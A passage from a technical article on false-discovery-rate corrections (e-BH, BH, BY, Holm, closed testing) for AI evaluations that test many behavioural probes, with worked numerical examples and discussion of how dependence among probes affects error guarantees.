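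For instance, suppose the evaluator runs the method three times on 200 probes at level 0.05, and each run flags ten. Eight probes are flagged every time, and the other two are different in each run. Each flagged probe gets an e-value of 200/(0.05 × 10) = 400 for that run, so across the three runs the eight stable probes average 400 and the six others average 133. At level 0.1, e-BH requires the eighth-largest average to be at least 250, and it flags exactly the eight stable probes. If the runs had produced the same lists at level 0.1, each flagged probe would get an e-value of only 200, and e-BH would flag nothing. Repeating the method can therefore make the list less dependent on chance, but each run may need a stricter level.

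### Every FDR method is e-BH in disguise

Ignatiadis and colleagues use the rule for scoring a single run to show, more generally, that any method with an FDR of at most α produces the same list as e-BH applied to some set of compound e-values.

For any such method, we can give each flagged probe the value m/(αR), as above, and every other probe zero. The values of the true nulls then add up to m/α times the FDP, so their expected total is m/α times the FDR. This is at most m, so the values are compound e-values. Each flagged probe's value exactly meets the e-BH threshold at k = R, and the zeros meet no threshold, so e-BH flags the same R probes. For instance, if BH flags 12 of 200 probes at level 0.1, each flagged probe gets a value of about 167.

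The crude bet that pays 20 dollars if the p-value is at most 0.05 does the same for a single test.

The theorem means that a statistician looking for a better FDR method can restrict the search to compound e-values without missing anything. For example, *Tiny but uniform improvements of adaptive BH procedures via compound e-values* (2026) uses them to make small improvements to versions of BH that estimate the number of true nulls from the data. The improved versions keep every flag the originals raise and occasionally add one.

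The theorem is less useful to an evaluator with a table of results. She can't calculate these compound e-values until the original method has produced its list, so they can't add anything to it. They also depend on the original method's assumptions, so rewriting BH as e-BH does not make it valid under arbitrary dependence. If BH limits the FDR only when the p-values are independent or positively dependent, the values built from its list are guaranteed to be compound e-values only in those cases.

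The theorem also doesn't make e-BH the best method for ordinary e-values. Compound e-values only have to keep the expected total for the true nulls within m, while each ordinary e-value for a true null must have an expected value of at most 1. If only two of the five probes are true nulls, their ordinary e-values have an expected total of at most 2, but their compound e-values could have an expected total of 5. e-BH treats both kinds alike, so it doesn't use the stricter limit. Xu and colleagues show that for ordinary e-values, another method can always keep e-BH's flags and sometimes add more, but that no method can do this for compound e-values.

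Wang and Ramdas proved that e-BH is the best of the methods that apply one increasing function to every e-value and then compare the sorted results with fixed thresholds. A better method has to combine e-values from different probes. Closed e-BH does this by averaging e-values over subsets of probes. In its basic form, it flags three of the five probes in the example. In *Admissibility and Complete Classes for False Discovery Rate Control with E-values*, Sun and Wang (2026) prove that for any method that limits the FDR for arbitrary e-values, some version of closed e-BH flags at least everything that method flags.

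## How do the p-value corrections used in AI evaluation fare when probes are dependent?

The e-BH procedure limits the FDR however the probes are related. In 2026, several authors published software or guidance to help AI evaluators correct for multiple comparisons, but their methods use p-values. Some of these corrections also remain valid under any dependence, but the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) has been proven to limit the FDR only when the p-values are independent or related in certain ways.

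### Corrections in current use

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. Without correction, 19.2% of the simulated evaluations contained at least one false difference. Independent tests would have given about 26%, but the six comparisons share models and questions. The Bonferroni correction reduced the rate to 4.2%. In his comparison of six real models, five of the 15 pairs had p-values below 0.05, and three survived the correction. Under another reasonable analysis, one of those three had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the cutoff of 0.0033.

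Holm's method is a less strict version of Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, flagging probes until a p-value exceeds its threshold. It keeps the FWER at or below α under any dependence. To see why, suppose m₀ nulls are true. When Holm's method first flags one of them, it has flagged at most m − m₀ other probes, so the threshold is at most α/m₀. A false flag thus requires at least one of the m₀ null p-values to be α/m₀ or less. The chance of this is at most m₀ × α/m₀ = α, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

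The Python library evalci turns a table of question-by-question results into comparisons corrected with either Holm's method or BH. Chandrahas (2026) used it to reanalyse the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 14,042 questions, applying Holm's method to all 36 pairs of models at the 5% level. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. He had only overall scores, so he couldn't pair the models' answers by question, and a paired test might have confirmed more of the gaps.

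BH would probably have given a different answer. A normal approximation from the same scores gives p-values of about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029 for the three gaps. Holm's method does not declare these three pairs different because the smallest p-value just misses its threshold of 0.05/3. BH at the same level would declare all 36 pairs different because the largest p-value, about 0.029, is below 0.05. Holm's method limits the FWER and BH limits the FDR, so an evaluator should choose between them before seeing the results.

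*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* has the widest comparison of corrections for AI evaluation. It uses simulations to compare eleven strategies, including no correction, on all pairs of 3 to 20 models that had answered the same test items. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, close to the 200 probes of the running example. The paper recommends the Romano-Wolf method when there are at least 30 items. This method repeatedly resamples the data and recomputes every comparison to estimate how the comparisons vary together, instead of assuming the worst-case dependence. It controls the FWER only approximately. With ten items from real benchmarks, its error rate was 7.8% at a nominal 5%. For fewer than 30 items, the paper recommends Shaffer's method, a refinement of Holm's.

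BH was the most powerful of the ten corrections. On graded scores, it separated the best model from every other model in 45.5% of simulated evaluations, compared with 41.5% for Romano-Wolf and 40.5% for Holm's method. The paper's recommendations are for limiting the FWER, so it includes BH only for reference.

Some AI researchers already use BH for exploratory work. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) studied software that rewrites prompts to improve a model's answers. They tested how twelve features of a prompt, such as redundant information, were associated with performance on five kinds of task. Of the 60 tests, 11 had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about three. Two remained significant after BH at the 5% level, and the researchers treat the rest as hypotheses for further work. The tests are dependent because GPT-4o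 scored all twelve features on the same prompts and the software often changed several features at once.

### What BH assumes

BH compares the k-th smallest p-value with kα/m. For 200 probes at level 0.1, the threshold is 0.0005 for the smallest p-value, 0.005 for the tenth smallest and 0.1 for the largest. If the p-values are independent, the FDR is at most αm₀/m, the same limit as for e-BH.

The limit also holds under a form of positive dependence called PRDS, short for positive regression dependence on a subset. Call a set D of possible results increasing if raising any of the p-values in a result never takes it out of D. The p-values satisfy PRDS if, for every true null i and every increasing set D,

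$$P\big((p_1,\dots,p_m)\in D \,\big|\, p_i \le t\big)\ \text{ never decreases as } t \text{ grows.}$$

For example, D could be the set of results for which BH flags fewer than five probes, because raising a p-value never lengthens the list. PRDS then means that the worse an unchanged behaviour happens to look, the less likely the list is to have fewer than five flags. False flags therefore tend to appear in longer lists, where each is a smaller share of the total.

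*The FDR-Linking Theorem* (Su, 2018) gives a simpler condition for one-sided tests on jointly normal statistics. PRDS holds if the statistic of each true null is non-negatively correlated with every other statistic. Correlations between the statistics of truly worse behaviours don't matter. But the evaluator doesn't know which nulls are true, so she would have to defend the condition for almost all of the 19,900 pairs among 200 probes.

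### Do AI probes satisfy PRDS?

Some features of an AI evaluation can push errors in the same direction. If a judge model scores the same transcripts for flattery and for false claims of success, an unlucky batch of transcripts may make both look worse. Comparing several new models with the same baseline on one probe has a similar effect, because every new model looks worse if the baseline happens to do unusually well. If the errors in the measured failure rates of all the models, including the baseline, are independent and equally large, the errors in any two of these comparisons have a correlation of 0.5.

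Comparing each version of a model with the one before it produces negatively correlated errors. Suppose an evaluator compares version 2 with version 1, and then version 3 with version 2, on the same probe. If version 2 has an unlucky run, it looks worse than version 1, and version 3 looks better than version 2. The errors in the two comparisons have a correlation of −0.5, so PRDS fails whenever at least one of the two nulls is true. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing both later versions with version 1, although that tests whether version 3 is worse than version 1 rather than version 2.

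Negative dependence can also arise between two probes in a single comparison. Suppose the new model has become more willing to help with fraud but no more likely to refuse harmless requests, and a judge scores both behaviours on the same transcripts. If the new model happens to refuse unusually often in these transcripts, it will seem worse on refusal and better on fraud. The evaluator might then flag only refusal, so that her whole list is false, whereas half of it would be false if she flagged both. Using separate prompts for the two probes would remove most of this dependence.

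Two-sided tests, which look for a change in either direction, don't generally satisfy PRDS even if the underlying normal statistics are positively correlated (Goeman, 2026, *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*). An evaluator looking only for worse behaviour can use one-sided tests instead, but studies that ask whether two models differ at all, like the reanalysis of MMLU scores, usually need two-sided tests.

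### The worst case and the BY correction

Without any assumption about dependence, the limit on BH's FDR is much weaker. Divide the range of p-values from 0 to α into m bins of width α/m. If a true null's p-value falls in bin k, BH flags it only if the list contains at least k probes, so it adds at most 1/k to the FDP. The chance of falling in each bin is α/m for a uniform p-value. The expected contribution of one true null is therefore at most

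$$\frac{\alpha}{m}\Big(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1m\Big).$$

The sum in brackets is the m-th harmonic number, which is 5.88 for m = 200. Adding up the contributions of at most 200 true nulls gives an FDR of at most 0.1 × 5.88, or 0.59.

The following case reaches this limit. Suppose no behaviour has worsened. With probability 0.1, one probe chosen at random gets a p-value below 0.0005 and all the others get p-values above 0.1. With probability 0.1/2, two random probes get p-values between 0.0005 and 0.001. With probability 0.1/3, three get p-values between 0.001 and 0.0015, and so on up to 200 probes. In all remaining cases, every p-value is above 0.1. Each p-value on its own can still be uniform, but the evaluator gets false flags 59% of the time.

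The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure (BY) allows for worst-case dependence by dividing every BH threshold by the harmonic number. For 200 probes at level 0.1, this amounts to running BH at level 0.017 and keeps the FDR at or below 0.1 under arbitrary dependence. Xu and colleagues explain that BY is equivalent to converting the p-values into e-values and applying e-BH. The calibrator divides the range from 0 to 0.017 into 200 equal bins and turns a p-value in bin k into an e-value of 2,000/k, which is the e-BH threshold for a list of k probes. Any p-value above 0.017 becomes an e-value of zero.

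BY is a poor choice for an evaluator who expects a short list. Its threshold for k flags is k/5.88 times the Bonferroni threshold, so it is stricter than Bonferroni for lists of five or fewer probes. If BY flags five or fewer probes, Bonferroni at the same level also flags all of them, and Bonferroni limits the FWER as well as the FDR.

### Su's intermediate result

Su asked what happens if only the true nulls are positively dependent on one another, while the truly worse behaviours can be related to them in any way. He proved that the FDR of BH is then at most

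$$\alpha\Big(1+\log\frac1\alpha\Big),$$

where log is the natural logarithm. At level 0.1, this is 0.33, and it does not grow with the number of probes. An evaluator who wants a limit of 0.1 under this assumption can run BH at level 0.0205.

The result follows from a more general theorem. Let FDR₀(x) be the FDR that BH would have at level x if the evaluator ran it on the true nulls alone. Under any dependence,

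$$\mathrm{FDR} \le \alpha + \alpha\int_\alpha^1 \frac{\mathrm{FDR}_0(x)}{x^2}\,dx.$$

If the true nulls are positively dependent on one another, FDR₀(x) is at most x. The integral is then at most log(1/α), which gives Su's bound.

The limit is above α because it allows for an adversary who sees the p-values of the true nulls and then chooses those of the worse behaviours. Suppose ten of 200 behaviours are worse and the smallest null p-value is 0.001. BH flags that null if the list of flagged behaviours has at least two entries, including the null itself. If all ten worse behaviours were on the list, the false flag would make up 1/11 of it. The adversary instead gives one worse behaviour a small p-value and the other nine large ones, so the false flag makes up half the list. Su proved that such an adversary can push the FDR close to his limit when α is small and there are many tests, even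 if the null p-values are independent.

For 200 probes, though, Su's correction is only slightly less strict than BY. The table gives the largest p-value each method allows on a list of a given length when its error rate is limited to 0.1. The error rate is the FWER for Bonferroni and the FDR for the other methods.

| Flags on the list | Bonferroni | BH | BH at Su's level | BY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
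| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.00010 | 0.000085 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 | 0.00051 | 0.00043 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.0050 | 0.0010 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.0051 | 0.0043 |

With fewer than about 70 probes, BY is less strict than Su's correction and needs no assumption about dependence. Su's correction becomes useful with thousands of tests, because the harmonic number in BY keeps growing with the number of tests.

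### The case for keeping BH

The worst cases are contrived. The p-values have to fall into specific bins in specific numbers to reach 0.59. Getting near Su's limit requires the evidence for real regressions to weaken just when an unchanged behaviour looks bad. Su shows that the logarithmic factor is unnecessary if the adversary doesn't know the smallest null p-value. Nothing in an ordinary evaluation would coordinate the results so precisely, although the trade-off between refusing and helping with fraud is a mild version of the same effect.

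Ordinary negative correlation seems to raise the false flag rate much less than the worst case does. Suppose both nulls are true for the two comparisons in the chain of three versions, and the statistics are normal with a correlation of −0.5. BH at level 0.1 produces a false flag less than 10.1% of the time, whereas the worst case for two tests is 15%. This calculation covers only two tests, so it doesn't establish what happens with 200.

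BH also performed well in simulations. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, when every null was true, meaning no model was better than another, BH at the 5% level found a false difference in 2.5% of evaluations with pass/fail scores, 3.5% with graded scores and 3.2% with ratings from 1 to 5. On real benchmark data, the figure was 2.1%. Su's theorem partly extends these results to cases where some nulls are false, because it bounds the FDR using only the behaviour of the true nulls. However, the bound requires the true nulls' error rate at every level from α to 1, and the simulations checked only 5%.

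Goeman simulated 200 normal test statistics with equal correlations between 0 and 0.9. He varied the share of true nulls from 10% to 90%, with real effects in the rest. BH's FDR stayed below the nominal 5% in every setting, including two-sided tests, for which PRDS doesn't hold. None of the correlations was negative, so the simulations don't cover chains of versions or opposing behaviours.

BH is good enough for a developer deciding which transcripts to read next, because it is easy to run, finds more than the alternatives and is unlikely to exceed its target by much. An evaluator who wants to certify a list can't treat the simulations as proof. She would have to argue that her probes satisfy PRDS, which she can't confirm from the results, or accept the thresholds of BY or e-BH.

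### Closed BH

In June 2026, Goeman published a version of BH that never flags fewer probes than the original and sometimes flags more. It uses the gap between α and αm₀/m, the stricter limit on the false discovery rate that BH actually meets. Earlier methods estimated m₀ from the data to close this gap, but they can miss probes that BH would flag, and none has been proven to control the false discovery rate under PRDS.

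For every s from 1 to m, closed BH checks whether the p-values would justify a given list if exactly s nulls were true. It then flags the longest list that passes for every s. If there are seven probes and all seven nulls are true, every flag is false, so once there is enough evidence for any flag, adding more doesn't increase the proportion of false flags. If only four nulls are true, a list of six must contain at least two true flags, so some of the evidence can be weaker.

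Goeman gives an example of seven tests with p-values 0.029, 0.029, 0.058, 0.058, 0.1, 0.19 and 0.2. At level 0.1, BH flags two of them and closed BH flags six. The sixth has a p-value of 0.19, which would not be significant at that level even if it were the only test. The FDR limit for the whole list is still valid under PRDS, but an evaluator might find it hard to defend such a flag to the model's developer.

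Closed BH also works under a condition weaker than PRDS. Let a be the threshold that closed BH applies when s equals the true number of nulls, m₀. This threshold depends on the p-values. The condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{m_0}\sum_{i\in N}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{p_i\le a\}}{a}\Big]\le 1.$$

The condition requires the expected value to be at most 1 even though a depends on the data. If a were fixed, the condition would always hold, because a null p-value is at most a with probability at most a. PRDS guarantees the condition, as do many other forms of dependence. If the expected value is γ, where γ is greater than 1, the FDR is at most γα. In Goeman's simulations, γ never exceeded 1.1, which would raise a limit of 0.05 to at most 0.055.

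The condition is a single inequality, whereas PRDS is a requirement on every true null and every increasing set. But the condition involves the unknown set of true nulls, so the evaluator can't check it on her own results and could estimate γ only by simulating an evaluation like hers. The corresponding condition for ordinary BH, with a = αR/m, is just a rearrangement of the claim that the FDR is at most αm₀/m.

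Closed BH barely improves on BH when the list of flagged probes is short. Goeman proved that with fewer than √m flags, closed BH gives the same list as a minimal improvement of BH that replaces m with m − 1 in the thresholds once BH has flagged something. With 200 probes, √m is about 14, and the replacement raises each threshold by only half a percent. Closed BH helps more when many behaviours have worsened and the tests are powerful enough to detect them.

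## What does dependence among probes still change?

The e-BH procedure keeps the FDR within its limit however the probes depend on each other. But the FDR is an average over the lists e-BH could produce, and dependence can make some lists far worse than that average, which matters because an evaluator gets only one. Dependence also affects how far the true FDR falls below the limit, and therefore how much power e-BH loses in exchange for its guarantee.

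### Two kinds of correlation

AI researchers often report that models with high scores on one benchmark tend to have high scores on others. For example, Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026), in *ProactBench*, compared the scores of 16 models on six standard benchmarks and found correlations between 0.64 and 0.97. They attribute these to a general level of capability that raises or lowers all six scores together.

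Correlation of this kind does not affect the limit on the FDR. When an evaluator compares two particular models, each model has a fixed but unknown long-run failure rate on each probe. Only the errors in the measured rates change when she repeats the evaluation, so the relevant dependence is between those errors. Two mathematics benchmarks with a correlation of 0.97 across models could still have independent errors if they use different questions and separate runs. Errors could also be correlated for behaviours that are unrelated across models, such as flattery and helping with fraud, if one judge scored both on the same transcripts.

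ProactBench could produce correlated errors. It tests whether a model notices needs that a user has implied but not stated, at the beginning, middle and end of a conversation, and an evaluator might treat these three stages as three probes. The 624 scored turns come from only 198 dialogues, GPT-5.4 judges every turn, and each model answers each turn once. If the sampled dialogues happen to suit one model badly, that model may look worse at all three stages.

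### Where shared errors come from

Large evaluations reuse many of their parts, and each of these can push the errors of several probes in the same direction:

- Several probes may use the same prompts or transcripts, so an unlucky sample affects them all.
- One judge may score every probe. Suppose the evaluator picks one of several judging instructions at random, and it happens to penalise long answers. If the new model is wordier than the old one, it will look worse on many probes at once. (A judge that would lean the same way in every repetition is biased, which makes the e-values themselves wrong.)
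- The evaluator may store one run of the baseline model and reuse its answers in several probes. If the baseline was lucky in that run, the new model looks worse on all of them.
- One random seed may control how the models choose their words. If every answer starts from the same sequence of random numbers, one unlucky number could tip many answers from refusal to compliance. Within a single probe, this would also break the independence between prompts that its e-value relies on.

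Evaluators save money by scoring the same transcripts on many dimensions. Petri's judge can score a transcript on 38 dimensions, and using separate transcripts for each would require 38 times as many. Some shared error is therefore likely to remain in any large evaluation.

### One shared error and 190 false flags

Suppose an evaluator runs e-BH on 200 probes at level 0.1. Ten behaviours are truly worse, and each has an e-value of 2,000. The other 190 null hypotheses are true, and their e-values are copies of a single number, which is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Each copy is a valid e-value because its expected value is 0.1 × 10 = 1.

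Nine times out of ten, the shared e-value is 0. The threshold for a list of ten is 200, so e-BH flags exactly the ten worse behaviours. The rest of the time, the shared e-value is 10, which is the threshold for a list of 200. e-BH then flags every probe, and 190 of the 200 flags are false, for an FDP of 95%. The FDR is

$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.095,$$

which is exactly the bound αm₀/m. The guarantee holds, yet one evaluation in ten tells the developer that the new model has got worse at everything.

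This example adapts the case Wang and Ramdas used to show that the bound can't be improved. In their version, the null e-values also become large at the same time, but the remaining e-values are all zero, so every flag is false. Real probes would not have identical e-values, but strongly correlated errors can have a similar effect.

The example can still occur under positive dependence, because copies of one number satisfy PRDS. BH applied to the p-values 1/E would produce the same lists. Under PRDS, BH controls the average FDP but does not limit the FDP of any individual list.

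### What protection against the worst case costs

Now suppose the 190 null e-values are independent, each still 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. On average, 19 of them equal 10. But e-BH flags a probe with an e-value of 10 only if it flags all 200 probes, so it makes a false flag only if all 190 null e-values equal 10, which has probability 10⁻¹⁹⁰. The FDR is practically zero, although the bound is still 0.095.

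The thresholds have to be strict enough for the shared error, so they are stricter than necessary here. If the evaluator knew that the null e-values were independent and could only be 0 or 10, she could run e-BH at level 0.5 and still have an FDR below 0.01. The threshold for ten flags would drop from 200 to 40, and she would find worse behaviours that she now misses. Without that knowledge, level 0.5 would be reckless, because if all 200 probes were null and shared an e-value that was 2 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, she would flag all of them half the time.

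An evaluator who partly knows the dependence can recover some of this power. Wang and Ramdas calculated how much she could boost e-values that compare two normal distributions whose means are three standard deviations apart. At level 0.05, she can multiply them by 1.37 under arbitrary dependence and by 7.88 under PRDS. An e-value of 30 would become 41 in the first case and 236 in the second.

Dependence also restricts how she can combine evidence from different probes. If two e-values are independent, their product is an e-value, so two values of 20 become 400. If both are copies of one e-value that is 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, their product is 100 with probability 0.1, so its expected value is 10, above the limit of 1 for an e-value. Under arbitrary dependence, the best method that treats all e-values alike is to average them, possibly after mixing in the constant 1, as Xu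 and colleagues explain. Averaging two values of 20 gives only 20. In *True and false discoveries with independent e-values* (2020), Vovk and Wang report that methods designed for independent e-values can greatly improve on averaging.

Another option is to learn the dependence from the data by resampling. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, gives an example from riboflavin production data. Holm's method, which allows for any dependence, rejected 53 hypotheses, while a resampling method that also limits the FWER rejected 74.

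### How much the FDP varies

Even weak correlations can matter when there are many probes. Suppose the evaluator again flags every p-value below 0.05, with 190 true nulls and 9.5 expected false flags. If the tests are independent, the number of false flags has a standard deviation of about 3. If the test statistics are normal and every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 7. At a correlation of 0.5, it is about 19. The standard deviation grows this much because the 190 nulls form 17,955 pairs, and each correlated pair adds a little to the variance.

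Mei, Yu and Jiang (2022), in *Asymptotic Uncertainty of False Discovery Proportion*, studied the same effect on the FDP under weak dependence, in which most pairs of tests are nearly uncorrelated. As the number of tests grows, the FDP approaches the same value as it would for independent tests, but it usually varies more around that value. In one of their simulations, 50 of 2,000 normal test statistics had real effects, and they rejected every hypothesis with a p-value below 0.02. The average FDP in this setting is about 44%. Over 1,000 repetitions, its standard deviation was 3.9 percentage points for independent tests and between 5.4 and 7.3 points for six weakly dependent designs.

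The difference was larger in genetic data. Mei and colleagues looked for genetic variants associated with the activity of the gene CCT8 in 210 people from three populations. They first removed the ten strongest shared factors from the test statistics to reduce the dependence, but allowing for the remaining correlations still made the estimated standard deviation of the FDP about four to seven times larger. In one group, the estimated FDP was 31.5%. Two standard deviations above that was 38% assuming independence and 62% allowing for the correlations. *Asymptotic Uncertainty of False Discovery Proportion for Dependent t-Tests* (Mei and Jiang, 2022) reports similar results for t-tests. These studies used fixed p-value cutoffs, so their figures don't apply directly to BH or e-BH, whose thresholds depend on the data.

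Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, tested BH on biological data in which every null hypothesis was true. In one set of simulations, they created 10,000 datasets, each with 100 observations of 10,000 sites on the genome, that reproduced the strong correlations found in real data. They also shuffled the group labels in real datasets, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance.

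At the 5% level, BH found nothing in more than 95% of the simulated datasets, as its guarantee requires. In some of the others, it flagged as many as 20% of the sites, or about 2,000 false findings. The effect was even stronger in real data on about 65 metabolites, small molecules measured in urine. BH found nothing in about 96% of the shuffled datasets, but in a few it flagged around 85% of the metabolites. Since every null was true, the correlations showed up in the number of false flags rather than in the FDP.

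A long list of flagged probes is therefore weak evidence that any of its entries are real. Even if e-BH flags 150 of 200 probes, a strong enough shared error could make all 150 flags mistaken. Kanduri and colleagues found that the BY correction made such lists rarer and shorter but reduced power somewhat, and that Bonferroni produced none in their comparison.

They also recommend checking how many findings appear in data with no real effects. With paired results and a margin of zero, an AI evaluator could create such data by flipping a coin for each prompt and, on heads, swapping the two models' results on every probe scored on that prompt. If e-BH often flags dozens of probes after this swapping, she should be wary of a long list in the real evaluation. Swapping preserves correlations within a prompt, but it spreads the effects of an error in a whole baseline run across both models' results.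 Finding few or no flagged probes therefore would not rule out every shared error.

Suppose the evaluator knew how the test statistics of the true nulls were actually distributed in her own evaluation, including any shared shift. For any cutoff, she could then work out how many true nulls lay beyond it, and so the exact share of flags that were false. In *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this would let her limit the FDP of every list, not just the average FDP, without modelling the dependence.

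In practice, she would have to estimate the distribution. Their method needs at least three separate statistics per hypothesis, which she might get by splitting the prompts, and its guarantee is only approximate for a finite number of tests. In AI evaluation, there is also the problem that if most behaviours get slightly worse, the cause could be a shared chance error or a small real decline in the model. A method that uses the bulk of the probes to estimate how true nulls behave could wrongly count a real decline as chance error.

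### Limiting the chance of a bad list

If a single bad list would be very costly, the evaluator can limit the probability that the FDP exceeds a stated share c:

$$P(\mathrm{FDP} > c) \le \beta.$$

Statisticians call this control of the false discovery exceedance. With c = 0.1 and β = 0.1, at least 90% of evaluations would produce a list with no more than 10% false flags. Controlling the FDR at 0.1 does not guarantee this, as Hemerik points out. One crude solution is to run e-BH at level 0.01, which makes every threshold ten times higher than at level 0.1. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the FDP exceeds 0.1 is then at most 0.01/0.1 = 0.1.

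A more efficient approach is closed testing, which considers every possible set of true nulls. For each set I of probes, the evaluator tests the hypothesis that none of the behaviours in I is worse. The average of their e-values is a valid e-value for this hypothesis under any dependence, so she rules the set out if the average is at least 1/β. The real set of true nulls is one of the sets she tests, and she rules it out with probability at most β. So with probability at least 1 − β, the following bound holds for every list L:

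$$\text{false flags in } L \;\le\; \max\{\,|L \cap I| : \text{the average e-value in } I \text{ is below } 1/\beta\,\}.$$

She can find out whether j flags on a list could be false without checking every subset of the 200 probes, which would be far too many. She takes the j smallest e-values on the list and adds other small e-values until the average is as low as possible. *Confidence and discoveries with e-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) gives a fast algorithm for this.

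With β = 0.05, the evaluator in the shared-error example rules out a set of probes when its average e-value reaches 20. If the shared e-value is 0, a set with one of the ten strong probes and all 190 nulls has an average of 2,000/191 ≈ 10.5, so she can't rule it out. Any set with two strong probes has an average of at least 4,000/192 ≈ 20.8, so she rules it out. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most one of the ten flags is false.

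If the shared e-value is 10, the 190 nulls average 10, so she can't rule out that all of them are true. The bound therefore allows for up to 190 false flags in a list of all 200 probes. She can still report the ten strong probes, because any set that includes one of them averages at least 3,900/191 ≈ 20.4. At β = 0.1, an average of 10 would have been enough to rule out the real set of nulls, so the bounds would have failed in this case, which is the one evaluation in ten where the method is allowed to fail.

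These bounds require stronger evidence than e-BH does. Suppose ten probes have equal e-values and the other 190 have e-values of zero. The table shows how large the ten e-values must be for each kind of guarantee.

| Guarantee for the list of ten | E-value needed |
|---|---|
| FDR at most 0.1, by e-BH | 200 |
| At most one false flag with 90% confidence, by closed testing | 960 |
| No false flags with 90% confidence, by closed testing | 1,910 |
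| FDP above 0.1 with probability at most 0.1, by e-BH at level 0.01 | 2,000 |

The second row requires an e-value of 960, nearly five times the 200 in the first. Because e-values grow by multiplication, reaching the higher value takes only about 30% more discordant pairs, assuming a fixed bet and a steady failure rate.

Vovk and Wang tried closed testing on a simulated dataset with 200 hypotheses, of which 100 had real effects of three standard deviations. Among the 50 hypotheses with the largest e-values, the method guaranteed at least 40 true discoveries with 90% confidence, but only 11 with 99% confidence. At 90% confidence, the longest list with at most 10% false discoveries had 31 hypotheses. On the same data, BY at level 0.05 rejected 55 hypotheses and BH rejected 87, though both limit only the average FDP.

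The evaluator can't avoid the extra loss of power by using a method unrelated to closed testing. In *Only Closed Testing Procedures are Admissible for Controlling False Discovery Proportions* (2019), Goeman, Hemerik and Solari proved that any method that limits the probability of a high FDP either is equivalent to closed testing or can be improved by it. She can still gain power by choosing better tests for the subsets, for example by using what she knows about the dependence.

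FDP bounds and e-BH can yield few or no discoveries when the evidence is weak. In *Discovery-Targeted False Discovery Rate Control*, Gao (2026) compared 3,170 genes in 15 breast tumours to find about 50 for follow-up at an error level of at most 0.5. One method based on FDP bounds found 28 genes, while another found none, as did two versions of e-BH. Gao's own method, which limits the FDR at a level chosen from the data, found 64 at a reported level of 0.24. Gao attributes the difference partly to the FDP bounds having to cover many possible lists at once, and partly to the slack in Markov's inequality for e-values. But the new method's guarantee requires independent p-values, and the activity of different genes is often strongly correlated.

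## What does the closure principle add?

e-BH requires every flagged e-value to reach the same threshold, so very strong evidence on one probe can't make up for slightly weak evidence on another. The e-closure principle leads to an improved method, closed e-BH, which weighs the e-values together. In the five-probe example, where e-BH flagged nothing, it flags three probes with the same limit on the FDR and still no assumption about dependence.

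### From closed testing to e-closure

The closure principle generalises closed testing, which tests every possible set of true nulls. The original 1976 version limits the FWER. The evaluator flags a probe only if she rejects every set that contains it, so she can flag a probe falsely only if she also rejects the set of all true nulls.

Suppose she rejects a subset when its average e-value is at least 10. In the five-probe example, she would flag only flattery. Every subset that includes it averages at least 13.4. She could not flag false claims of success, because their average with fraud and insults is only 7.8.

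Each of these tests gives a yes or a no. That suits the FWER, where a list either contains a false flag or doesn't, but the FDP can also take values in between. Xu and colleagues therefore replace the tests with an e-collection, which has one non-negative statistic E_S for every subset S. The statistic for the true set of nulls must have an expected value of at most 1. A list L is allowed if

$$E_S \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{|L\cap S|}{|L|}\quad\text{for every subset } S,$$

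where |L| is the number of probes on the list and |L ∩ S| is the number of those that belong to S.

The second fraction is the FDP that the list would have if S were exactly the set of true nulls. The larger it is, the stronger the evidence against S must be. At level 0.1, the evaluator needs an e-value of 10 against a subset that contains the whole list and 5 against a subset that contains half of it. She needs no evidence against a subset that contains no flagged probe.

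The proof that this limits the FDR takes two lines. The true set of nulls N is one of the subsets, so every allowed list satisfies

$$\mathrm{FDP}(L)=\frac{|L\cap N|}{|L|}\le \alpha E_N,$$

$$\mathrm{FDR}=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FDP}(L)]\le \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[E_N]\le\alpha.$$

The first inequality holds for all allowed lists at once, so the evaluator may choose among them after seeing the results.

Xu and colleagues also prove the converse, that every method with an FDR of at most α is a case of e-closure. They give each subset S the value |A ∩ S|/(α|A|), where A is the list the method produces, or 0 if A is empty. For the true set of nulls, this value is FDP/α, so its expected value is FDR/α, which is at most 1. The values therefore form an e-collection, and A meets the condition with equality for every S. For example, if BH flags 12 of 200 probes at level 0.1, a subset that contains three of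 the 12 gets a value of (3/12)/0.1 = 2.5.

These values come from a finished list, so they can't add anything to it, as with the earlier theorem about compound e-values. In *Anchored multiple testing*, Ramdas (2026) calls them "self-referential" and notes that they allow only the original list and the empty one. To flag more, a statistician has to find larger e-values that are still valid.

### Merging e-values by averaging

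Closed e-BH starts from one e-value per probe and uses the average over each subset:

$$E_S=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}E_i.$$

As in closed testing, this average is a valid e-value for S whatever the dependence.

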